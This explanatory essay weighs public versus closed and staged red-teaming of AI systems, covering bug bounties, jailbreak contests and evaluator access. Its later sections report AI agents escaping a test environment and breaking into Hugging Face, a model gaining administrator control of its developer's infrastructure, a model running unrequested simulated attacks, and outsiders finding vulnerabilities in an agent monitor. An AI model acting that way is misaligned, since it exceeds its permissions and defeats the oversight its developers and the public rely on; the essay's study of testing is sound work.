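# Whether AI developers should let the public probe their systems for weaknesses

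## Who tests an AI system, and with what access

AI systems fail in ways that their developers do not foresee. To find those failures, a developer can rely on its own staff, bring in outsiders of its choosing, or let anyone try. The choice affects which failures are found. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions two games to nil. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI opened the program to the public five days later for a long weekend, and that the program lost 42 of 7,257 games.

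In public probing, a developer lets anyone, or anyone who signs up, try to make its system fail. In closed testing, the developer's staff or outsiders it has selected test the system before or apart from public access. Some of the clearest evidence on the difference comes from game-playing programs, but most of the argument today concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give an answer its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions.

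### From staff only to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud access, downloadable and fully open. These levels describe who may use a system, which is slightly different from who may test it. A developer can let outsiders test an unreleased model, or sell access to a model and still forbid attempts to break it.

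In the most closed arrangement, only the company's employees test the system. They can work on any version, including unfinished ones, for as long as the company's schedule allows, and the company decides whether to share the results with outsiders. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal teams are useful early on, to learn where outside testers should look, and wherever legal problems or trade secrets make it impractical to bring outsiders in.

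Developers also recruit experts to test their systems. OpenAI has done so for its leading models since 2022, starting with DALL·E 2, an image generator. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. What these experts can learn depends heavily on which version they test. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four: a model with no safeguards yet, which can show what the system is capable of but not how the product will behave; a model with some safeguards; an unreleased model with nearly all of them; and the released product. The experts report their findings in a set format to the developer, which may then publish a selection in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release and describes its tests and risks. Developers can also contract out testing of the systems around a model. OpenAI has brought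 in a security firm, Cathedral Systems, to test its AI infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), are outsiders that answer to a state rather than to the company. They still depend on the company's goodwill for access, and they have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong, so they tend to find the obvious weaknesses.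 The institute and the developer learn the results, and the public sees only what they publish.

A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment for reported weaknesses that meet stated conditions. In an invited bounty, the developer chooses who can take part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened applications on 23 April and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety. OpenAI invited a vetted list of specialists and reviewed applications from others. A non-disclosure agreement covers everything participants type, receive and find. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2026) later doubled the reward, added GPT-5.6 and set 27 July as the last day for testing GPT-5.5.

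Participants in such a programme may attack a version of the system that the public cannot buy. In the bounty described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants tested an existing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behind a prototype of a new set of filters. An invite-only programme can also be open to applicants. Anthropic used that label for the new programme when it moved its testers on to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but it continued to accept applications, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

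An open challenge has a time limit but does not select its testers. Anthropic ran one from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Other contests include models from many developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, funded by AISI and several developers. Contestants attacked 22 models identified by false names. Several of those models had not yet been released, so public testing can take place before launch.

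A later contest on the same platform, Gray Swan Arena, gave each contestant a different set of false names for its 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counts 464 participants in its final data. Under such rules, contestants know that an attack worked but not whose model it worked on. The organisers know both and decide what to publish. Governments have tried the format too. In late 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and the US standards institute NIST ran an exercise open to every US resident. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to test three language models.

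After general release, anybody who can open an account can test the finished product while it is on sale. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released product fully reflects the safeguards in force, including the monitoring of users and the enforcement of rules against them. The drawback is that testers learn about weaknesses after people have started using the product. Who else learns of a weakness now depends on the finder. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) reports that finders usually tell nobody, email one company, or post the weakness on social media. Longpre attributes this partly to the law. Researchers who test for ordinary software bugs often have a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules, but Longpre found no such protection for most weaknesses peculiar to AI.

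Some developers invite reports on released products, but may accept them for only some kinds of weakness. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) sets out the terms of OpenAI's public safety bounty. The bounty covers cases in which hostile text hijacks an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf, for instance in a web browser). It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI reserves for private campaigns on particular kinds of harm.

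At the most open end, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloadable models, which usually come with their weights and architecture while other parts stay private, from fully open ones, which also come with their source code, training data and documentation. Either way, anyone can study or alter the model on their own machines for as long as they like, without reporting to anyone, and the developer cannot call the copies back. The developer can instead offer the model through a controlled interface, an approach the researcher Toby Shevlane named "structured access". As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, this approach lets the developer enforce rules, watch what users do and withdraw access.

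### Number, depth and publicity

A developer can decide separately how many people test its system, how much access they get, and how public their findings are. People arguing about "openness" often treat these as a single choice.

A tester with black-box access can send inputs and read the replies, as any customer can. A tester with white-box access can see the weights and the internal activity of the network, and can retrain the model. Gray-box access falls between the two. The tester can't see the weights but can run the system on any input and read its outputs, including figures that customers never see, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues define gray-box access more broadly, to include a limited view of the model's internal states and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box"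 access, which covers things like source code, training data and the company's own test results.

The value of access to a model also depends on what the tester knows about it and how much time the tester has. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat model access, information and time separately. An evaluator with the model's weights and four days may learn less than one with a plain chat window, the company's internal test reports and two months.

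Many people can test a system with shallow access, as in the contests on Gray Swan Arena, where hundreds of people worked through a web page. A single institute can have deep access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside evaluators commonly get black-box access and that anything more is at the developer's discretion. Only publishing a model's weights gives many people deep access, and that access is permanent.

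How much testers make public also varies, regardless of how many of them there are. Two hundred testers can sign a non-disclosure agreement, while one graduate student with a free account can post a working jailbreak. Coordinated disclosure falls between secrecy and immediate publication. The finder reports a weakness privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after an agreed time. Testers can also publish that a weakness exists, or how often attacks succeeded, without publishing the attack itself. Someone can therefore consistently want ten thousand people to test a system and want their best attacks kept private.

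### Averages, worst cases and exploits

A slightly faulty latch on a front door might fail to catch one windy evening, letting in a passer-by who tries the handle. If the same push does nothing the next evening, that was a single failure. But if someone discovers that lifting the handle while pushing opens the door every time, they have found an exploit, a repeatable way of making a system fail, and they can teach it to other people. A count of everyone who ever tried the handle would still make the door look secure, since almost all of them stayed outside.

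That count measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does against typical opponents or inputs. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the most damaging ones. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of ordinary use that consists of input *x*, and *f*(*x*) the probability that the system fails on it. The average failure rate is the sum of *p*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) over all inputs, while the worst-case failure rate is the largest value of *f*(*x*). Suppose one input makes up a millionth of ordinary use and always causes a failure, and no other input ever does. The average failure rate is then 0.000001, but the worst-case rate is 1, and an attacker who knows that input can cause a failure on every try.

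A developer can estimate an AI system's average behavior by sampling ordinary use, but finding its worst behavior requires searching for it. If testers find nothing, that shows only that those particular testers found nothing with the time and access they had. Much of the disagreement over public probing is about how much more the public would find.

In practice, a single failure and an exploit differ by degree. OpenAI's public safety bounty accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the agent misbehaves at least half the time. The same distinction matters in the Dota 2 experiment. When OpenAI (2019) announced the public games, it wanted to know how far the program is "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". The program's 42 defeats do not answer that question without evidence of whether the winners could repeat their wins.

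### Where the word "red-teaming" comes from

In red-teaming, people or programs act as opponents and try to make a system fail. The colour comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, and during the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red was the Soviet Union (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified computer systems, and the practice spread through the software industry, where "tiger team" once meant much the same thing.

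*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red-teaming to AI. The term became common only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to then. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers". That describes closed testing fairly well, but the order did not require testing to be closed, and according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), the term's meaning is still unsettled. A company that says it red-teamed a model may have used a dozen contractors or several hundred strangers. Majumdar and colleagues object that the military practice challenged a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly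 attack a model they have already built.

### The question and three answers

The questions for a developer are whether to consent to public probing of its system, at what stage, and under what conditions. People will probe a released product with or without the developer's consent, but consent affects what they can safely try and whom they tell. Probing can happen before release, at release, or long after. The conditions include which version testers get, how much access and time they have, and the rules on publishing their findings.

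One position is that developers should let anyone test their systems, and early, because a large and varied crowd will find failures that a chosen team overlooks. Another is that only staff and vetted outsiders should do the testing, because a crowd can also find and spread attacks before the developer can fix the weaknesses behind them. A third is that developers should start with a small trusted group and admit more people as repairs hold up and as the harm from a leaked weakness becomes tolerable.

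## The case for opening systems to the public

The case for letting anyone test an AI system early is that some serious weaknesses lie in situations the developer did not think of. The developer's own team is badly placed to find them because its members share assumptions, languages and habits, so more hours from the same people add little. Outsiders are numerous and varied, and many of them want to break the system. Some weaknesses will therefore surface only once the public has it. It is better for this to happen early, while little is at stake and the developer is paying attention to reports.

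Different people have defended different steps in the argument, and some are much stronger than others. The weakest is the claim that only the public could have found certain flaws.

### Tests the developer has already seen

In the 2010s AI companies advertised their systems' victories over champion players as steps towards general intelligence. Chollet (2019) objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that such a victory measures skill at one game and shows little about how a system handles anything new. He argued that a developer can produce skill at a task by writing its own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying more training data. With unlimited data, a program could master any video game just by finding the most similar stored situation and copying the action recorded with it, but it would have no good response to a situation unlike any it had stored.

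One of Chollet's examples was OpenAI Five. The program had trained on 45,000 years of play, but he called it "very brittle" because, within days of getting access, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters (OpenAI's announcement gives 17). The program won over 99% of its public games, so "brittle" can only describe its worst case. OpenAI had reason to expect such losses. When it announced the public games, it wrote that it had known clever strategies would beat its earlier one-against-one program.

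Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, where the situations are new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, where they must also be new to the developer. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind that appear in intelligence tests. A particular puzzle might be new to the program, but its programmer knew what such puzzles looked like, had worked out how to solve them and had turned the method into code.

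A developer that writes its own tests therefore can't measure developer-aware generalization, because it has already seen every situation in them. If it hires outsiders and tells them what to look for, it has much the same problem. Somebody the developer does not control has to choose the situations. Chollet was writing about measuring intelligence rather than making systems safe, but the point also applies to safety, because an attacker will choose situations without consulting the developer.

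This is a good argument for independent testers, but it doesn't require a crowd. Chollet asked for tasks unknown to both the system and its developers, and a single examiner with a sealed set of tasks could supply them. But once the developer has studied a winning strategy, the next measurement needs a new one. A large public can keep supplying new strategies for longer than one examiner can, provided that people keep trying.

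### Surprises from the first users

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to GPT-3, an early language model. It had built its rules and monitoring around the dangers it expected, and it worried most about political disinformation. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output, because propagandists had previously written long misleading texts by hand. But a pilot study of longer texts showed that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the company came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk.

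So developers do fail to foresee how people will misuse their systems. This case is weaker evidence that the unforeseen misuse is serious, since medical spam is probably less harmful than the influence operations OpenAI had prepared for.

A more worrying case came in 2026, when OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The case supports the claim about unforeseen situations quite strongly, but the failures appeared inside the company, before the public had the model.

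### What a team has in common

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a weakness lies somewhere nobody on the team would look. The team's chance of finding it then can't exceed 70%, however long they search. Hiring someone with the same background doesn't raise that limit, but hiring someone with different habits might.

Critics of in-house red-teaming give several reasons to think that it can achieve only so much. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* lists three: the testing is not sufficiently blinded, it favours categories of harm drawn up by the developer over those that users might name, and the teams are not diverse enough. Developers concede the last point. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, a joint recommendation by several providers, says that "diverse perspectives are needed" because models will operate in such varied conditions.

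The researchers Louisa Bartolo, Dominique Carlon and Noah Giansiracusa write in *We need a better way to find AI's dangerous flaws*, published by Fast Company Middle East, that the range of possible inputs is far too large for any one team to explore. They cite *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, whose conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended with it begging him to leave his wife. Microsoft's internal red teams had missed that behaviour.

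A developer that opens its system to the public doesn't need to know in advance what kind of person its testing team is missing. This is one advantage over recruiting more varied testers, which a developer could do while keeping the system closed. In late 2024, Humane Intelligence and Singapore's media regulator ran an exercise on cultural bias that covered nine countries and languages. A developer could commission similar work from people it had chosen in those countries.

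### Many eyes

Programmers have a well-known version of this argument. Eric Raymond wrote in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people can read a program's code, somebody will find each mistake easy to spot. Security specialists who favour open code reason the same way.

Allowing the public to examine a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web relied on. Although the code was public, the flaw had been in released versions for about two years before professionals at Google and a Finnish security company found it. This supports openness, because outsiders could examine the code without asking anyone, but it also suggests that a few skilled people may do most of the useful work.

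*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports that the organisers of the open American exercise, which drew 457 people, picked testers for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. The open round can be seen as partly a talent search, and it may have turned up people whom no developer would have thought to invite. The paper argues that a large and diverse group of testers is valuable, but it doesn't compare the group with a closed team working on the same models.

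The analogy with open-source software is also weaker for language models because people who read code can often find the faulty line and propose a correction, while people who talk to a chatbot see only its answers and can report a problem without knowing its cause. This makes trial and error more necessary, as Bartolo and her co-authors stress in Fast Company Middle East, but it isn't equivalent to reviewing the design, even when many people take part.

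Outsiders' motivation also matters. People in a contest look for whatever earns points. In the American exercise, that meant getting a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make mistakes, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Skill at these tasks may carry over to more dangerous ones, but the scores alone can't show whether it does. Outside contests, some of the most motivated people want to exploit weaknesses rather than report them.

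### Could only the public have found it?

Closed testing might have found some of the weaknesses that developers missed and members of the public later discovered. Microsoft's testers missed the behavior that Roose's conversation with Bing revealed, but they might have found it with another month, or with one more tester who held long, personal conversations with the system. The Dota 2 players who beat OpenAI Five had a whole weekend of games to learn from, and a developer could in principle pay people to play that many.

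A fair comparison between the public and a closed team would give both the same version of the system, the same access and a similar number of hours. Suppose a closed team finds 40 weaknesses in a month. The public then tests the system without seeing the team's list and finds 50, including 12 that the team missed. The developer tells the team that it missed 12, without describing them, and gives it another month. If the team finds 11 of them, the public was faster, but the team could have found nearly all of them with more time. If the team finds none, the case for the public is much stronger, particularly if the team's members came from varied backgrounds and had already stopped finding anything new.

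It would also help to know what the successful outsiders had that the team lacked. If a weakness shows up only in a language that no tester spoke, the developer can hire someone who speaks it. Other weaknesses might appear only when thousands of people use the system at once, or after months of ordinary use. No small team can easily reproduce those conditions, so these are the best candidates for weaknesses that only the public could find.

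Developers are getting better at simulating public use. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations through an unreleased model to estimate how that model will behave after launch. OpenAI says this exposed one kind of misbehaviour before release. The method weakens the claim that only real users can reveal such problems in a new model. But the conversations came from users of earlier models, so the developer still needed the public, and old conversations can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

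Advocates of public probing can make much of their case without claiming that only the public can find certain weaknesses. A developer has a reason to let the public try if it would find some weaknesses sooner or more cheaply than a closed team would. The decision then depends on how much time or money this would save and how much the attempts would harm everyone else.

### Learning by release

OpenAI has made the fullest case for early release. By March 2022 it was arguing that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It now calls this approach "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the approach by comparing two ways AI might progress. If very powerful AI arrives in a single jump, today's systems offer little practice for it, and a developer should treat them with great caution. OpenAI took that view in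 2019, when it at first withheld the language model GPT-2. If progress comes in small steps, each system is practice for the next, and, in the company's words, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives people time to adapt, and its *Our approach to AI safety* adds that first-hand experience brings people into the debate more effectively. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was still making the argument in November 2026, when he told a conference that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. The remark appears in 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report.

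OpenAI earns money from the releases that this argument recommends, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it. The argument depends largely on whether one system's failures resemble those of the next. If they do, an early, embarrassing failure can help developers prevent more serious ones later. However, OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

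The argument also assumes that little is at stake yet, which was easier to believe of GPT-3 than of the systems of 2026. In October Altman argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them, as Revell (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*. By November he was saying it would be "very bad" to treat the next four years like the last four, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

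Some of the danger now comes before release, when public probing can't help. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that Altman said in September that older safety frameworks concentrated on the risks of deploying finished models, and that newer ones have to cover the development of a model. Two months later, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass successive capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Under such a rule, a company could still learn from release, but it could not rely on release to discover whether its basic safeguards worked.

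Gradual deployment is also narrower than public probing. GPT-3 started as a private beta, and OpenAI ended its waiting list only after it became more confident that it could detect misuse. Ordinary customers then used the model for their own purposes while the company monitored their use. Inviting people to break a system goes further, so OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is only indirect evidence for doing that.

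### Protected or used

Another argument for openness holds even if the public finds nothing new. AI systems can harm people who have never used them, for instance through defamation or election interference. "You cannot opt out of these risks simply by not using these AI systems", Bartolo and her co-authors write in Fast Company Middle East. They conclude that once a product is on the market, everyone is entitled to know what problems testers have found in it. They accept a case for secrecy before release, but after release they would forbid non-disclosure agreements for testers, because a company that finds a problem in private can ignore it and hope that nobody notices.

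This is a strong argument for publishing results but a weaker one for letting everyone probe. People who live below a dam can reasonably demand the inspection report, but that doesn't entitle each of them to drill into the concrete. A developer could meet the demand for information by publishing everything that testers in a closed program found, if people trusted those testers. But publishing a working attack might harm the bystanders whose rights are at issue.

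Bartolo and her co-authors also complain that companies already get this work for free, since a developer can use the jailbreaks that users post online to adjust its safeguards. They want companies to pay for public red-teaming, with larger firms paying a greater share.

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) turns this worry into a question about the whole practice: "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" The study, from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events, beginning with the one at DEF CON in 2023, which the Alliance had helped to host. These methods are good for learning how organisers and participants understand what they are doing, but they can't show whether a crowd finds more weaknesses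 than a closed team.

People disagree about what counts as a failure, and the study does offer this as a reason to involve the public, largely apart from any help they give in finding failures. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races, apparently because of a hidden measure against bias. Critics disagreed about what the model should have done instead, and testing could not settle that. One organiser told Singh and colleagues that a public competition made sense because a broad range of people has to keep defining safety. A developer's staff can look for outputs that break its rules, but they have no special authority over what the rules should be.

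For the same reason, the researchers think public events offer too little. People at these events could evaluate only systems that companies had already built, and had no direct say over those still in development. Singh and colleagues value the events as public education, but they want people's everyday experience of harm to inform the work much earlier, and they want somebody to be accountable for what is done with the findings.

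## The case for closed testing, and for opening in stages

People who favour closed testing usually accept that a developer's own staff will miss things. They want outsiders to test the system too, but only outsiders chosen for their knowledge and their ability to keep a secret. This approach makes most sense for systems whose failures could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network.

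### What chosen testers can do

Suppose a chatbot answers a forbidden question about a virus with a ten-step laboratory procedure. Anyone can see that the safeguards failed, but it takes a virologist to see that step six is wrong and the procedure would never work. OpenAI asked scientists to assess how well its o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for such experts to grow, because the better a model reasons, the more a tester has to know to judge how dangerous its answers are.

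This is a good reason to have experts judge the results of testing, but a weaker reason to restrict who can test. A developer could let anyone attack the model and still pay specialists to judge the results.

Deeper access gives closed testing a firmer advantage. A test on a model with its safeguards in place mostly measures the safeguards. However often the model refuses, testers don't learn what an attacker who got past the refusals would gain. To find out, they need a version without safeguards, which a developer can't release to the public without also giving it to attackers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received such a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's unedited written reasoning. The UK institute AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week in 2025 with tools that the public does not have, according to BrainAI Pro's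 *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both relaxed some outer safeguards, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports.

Closed testing also makes it easier to keep weaknesses secret. Ahmad and colleagues worry that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and a developer can enforce a contract with a hundred named testers more easily than it can enforce contest rules on ten thousand strangers.

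Finally, a chosen team can run the same test twice under the same conditions. If the team breaks through 30 times in 1,000 tries in May and 10 times in 1,000 tries in July, the developer has some reason to think its repairs worked. In an open contest, the success rate might have fallen because the best attackers stayed away. But public tests can be rigorous too. DeepMind tested its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, against online players who did not know they were playing a program.

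A closed test can even keep its questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A single examiner with sealed tasks would satisfy Chollet, and this pilot comes close to that.

Such measurements can be precise without being very informative. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. METR also warned that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it analysed the results.

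### How OpenAI runs a closed test

OpenAI starts by asking who might cause harm with a model, what kind of harm, and to whom. Its staff draw up a first list of priorities, which the outside testers then broaden or sharpen. OpenAI uses the priorities to decide whom to recruit. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it gave most weight to experience with misleading images and bias. For GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, it worked with more than 100 testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They tested successive versions in four phases from March to late June 2024, using an internal tool for the first three and the iPhone app for the fourth.

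It is hard to choose which version of a model to test. A half-finished model with no safeguards may not show the worst that the final one could do. Ahmad and colleagues warn that such a model is often harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what it will be capable of after further training. Their findings may also be obsolete by the time the developer has added safeguards. The interface also affects the results. Direct programmatic access lets testers send inputs automatically, the ordinary app better shows what customers will encounter, and a purpose-built platform can show several answers side by side.

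For each finding, testers record the exchange, the type of problem and how serious they think it is. OpenAI must then decide whether its policies cover the behaviour. During the tests of GPT-4o, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. This could help impostors, and it is also a defect, because the model should use only its preset voices. OpenAI added safeguards and built a test to detect when the model used any other voice.

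Ahmad and colleagues emphasize turning findings into tests that a developer can repeat. Open-ended testing of DALL·E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own, then used GPT-4 to check whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 refused the bad ones or rewrote them sufficiently. In this way, a few people's discoveries can become a test that takes little effort to run on every later version. But passing it shows only that the old weaknesses and close variants of them have not come back.

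Software may be able to supply the variety of attacks that a small team lacks. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated attackers tended to repeat known tactics or invent new ones that did not work, so it trained an attacking model with rewards both for succeeding and for differing from its own past attempts. This model produced a wider range of effective attacks than earlier software had, but that range may still be much narrower than what people come up with.

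Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the procedure. OpenAI keeps changing its models after launch, so findings go out of date. The work costs more than smaller organisations can afford, and testers can suffer from thinking like attackers and reading harmful material all day. Early access also gives testers an unfair head start in their own research or business, which an open contest largely avoids. The paper ends by calling for people outside the company to set the thresholds for acceptable risk, and for more work to incorporate the public's views on how models should behave.

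### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that a test just before launch comes too late to stop some of the dangers of powerful AI. Before launch, someone may steal the model's weights, an employee may secretly misuse the model, or the model may pursue aims that nobody gave it, either during training or while the company's staff are using it. A car, by contrast, is dangerous mainly when people drive it, so it makes sense to crash-test it before sale. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a product from sale, but someone can steal the weights for as long as the company stores them.

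In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI took days to find out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. An experimental version of GPT-6 Astra, which later became the company's flagship model, also gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that staff did not notice immediately.

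Public probing could not have prevented either incident, because the public had no access to these systems. But relying on the developer looks no better, since OpenAI's staff had full access and still overlooked what was happening for a time.

METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely in-house, forecast what future models will be able to do, secure the weights, disclose how they make decisions about risk, and protect whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release necessary, and it did not conclude that everyone should have access to unfinished models. However, it complained that a focus on closed-door tests by a few selected organisations ignores the benefits of openness, so its position only partly supports the case for closed testing.

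The case for closed testing supports letting some outsiders work inside the company well before release, and there is some evidence that they find weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. A contest on a public website could not have found these, because the public has no access to the monitoring system.

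### Opening in stages

Opening in stages keeps early misuse rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse a certain function. A trial with 500 people has about a 5% chance of including such a person, and vetting should lower that chance, while a release to ten million users would include about a thousand such people. A developer can also hold back the most dangerous functions for longer.

The same arithmetic also makes faults harder to find. If one user in 10,000 would stumble on a certain weakness, the trial has only a 5% chance of revealing it. A first stage without problems is therefore weak evidence that the next will have none. Small stages are better at limiting damage than at showing that a system is ready for more people, unless the people in them are actively trying to break it.

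OpenAI released its Astra model in stages. In August 2026 the company paused work related to the model because it could not rule out that Astra could write working attacks on software flaws that nobody else knew about. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the release, which followed about a month later. Approved members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals, could use Astra for authorised security research. Selected businesses also got the model immediately, and OpenAI planned to extend it to developers and paying ChatGPT users within days.

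A few days isn't long for evidence to accumulate. OpenAI has been much slower to share the riskiest functions. Daybreak already had two tiers: Blue, for defensive work with general models, and Red, for specialised models that refuse fewer risky requests. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which it calls a major step up from its earlier security model. The company at first limited it to some Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). So Astra is a good example of holding back a function, but not of widening access as evidence comes in. Daybreak members also mostly use these models to look for flaws in other people's software, rather than to try to defeat the models' own safeguards.

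Closed testing produced the more direct evidence. AISI tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and found that the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks nobody had asked for. A public trial of the finished product would have left those filters on. Astra also went through a voluntary White House review. Altman told reporters that officials asked for no changes to the company's safety measures after the review.

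In 2026 Anthropic divided access differently, releasing one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This lets a company give trusted users more access without training a separate model for them. But anyone who gets past the stricter safeguards reaches the same model the company meant to reserve for those users.

Holding back functions also hinders defenders. The Vanguard USA relays reports of complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use models with published weights and no guardrails. This serious objection gets stronger as the published models improve. OpenAI can reply that its restricted model has helped defenders, since officials said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and that these had since been patched. But that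 helps only defenders whose software OpenAI or its customers choose to examine, and others have to wait.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside a company with staff-like access, so they can examine a model during training and ask how the company made its decisions. Several AI companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month, promising to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

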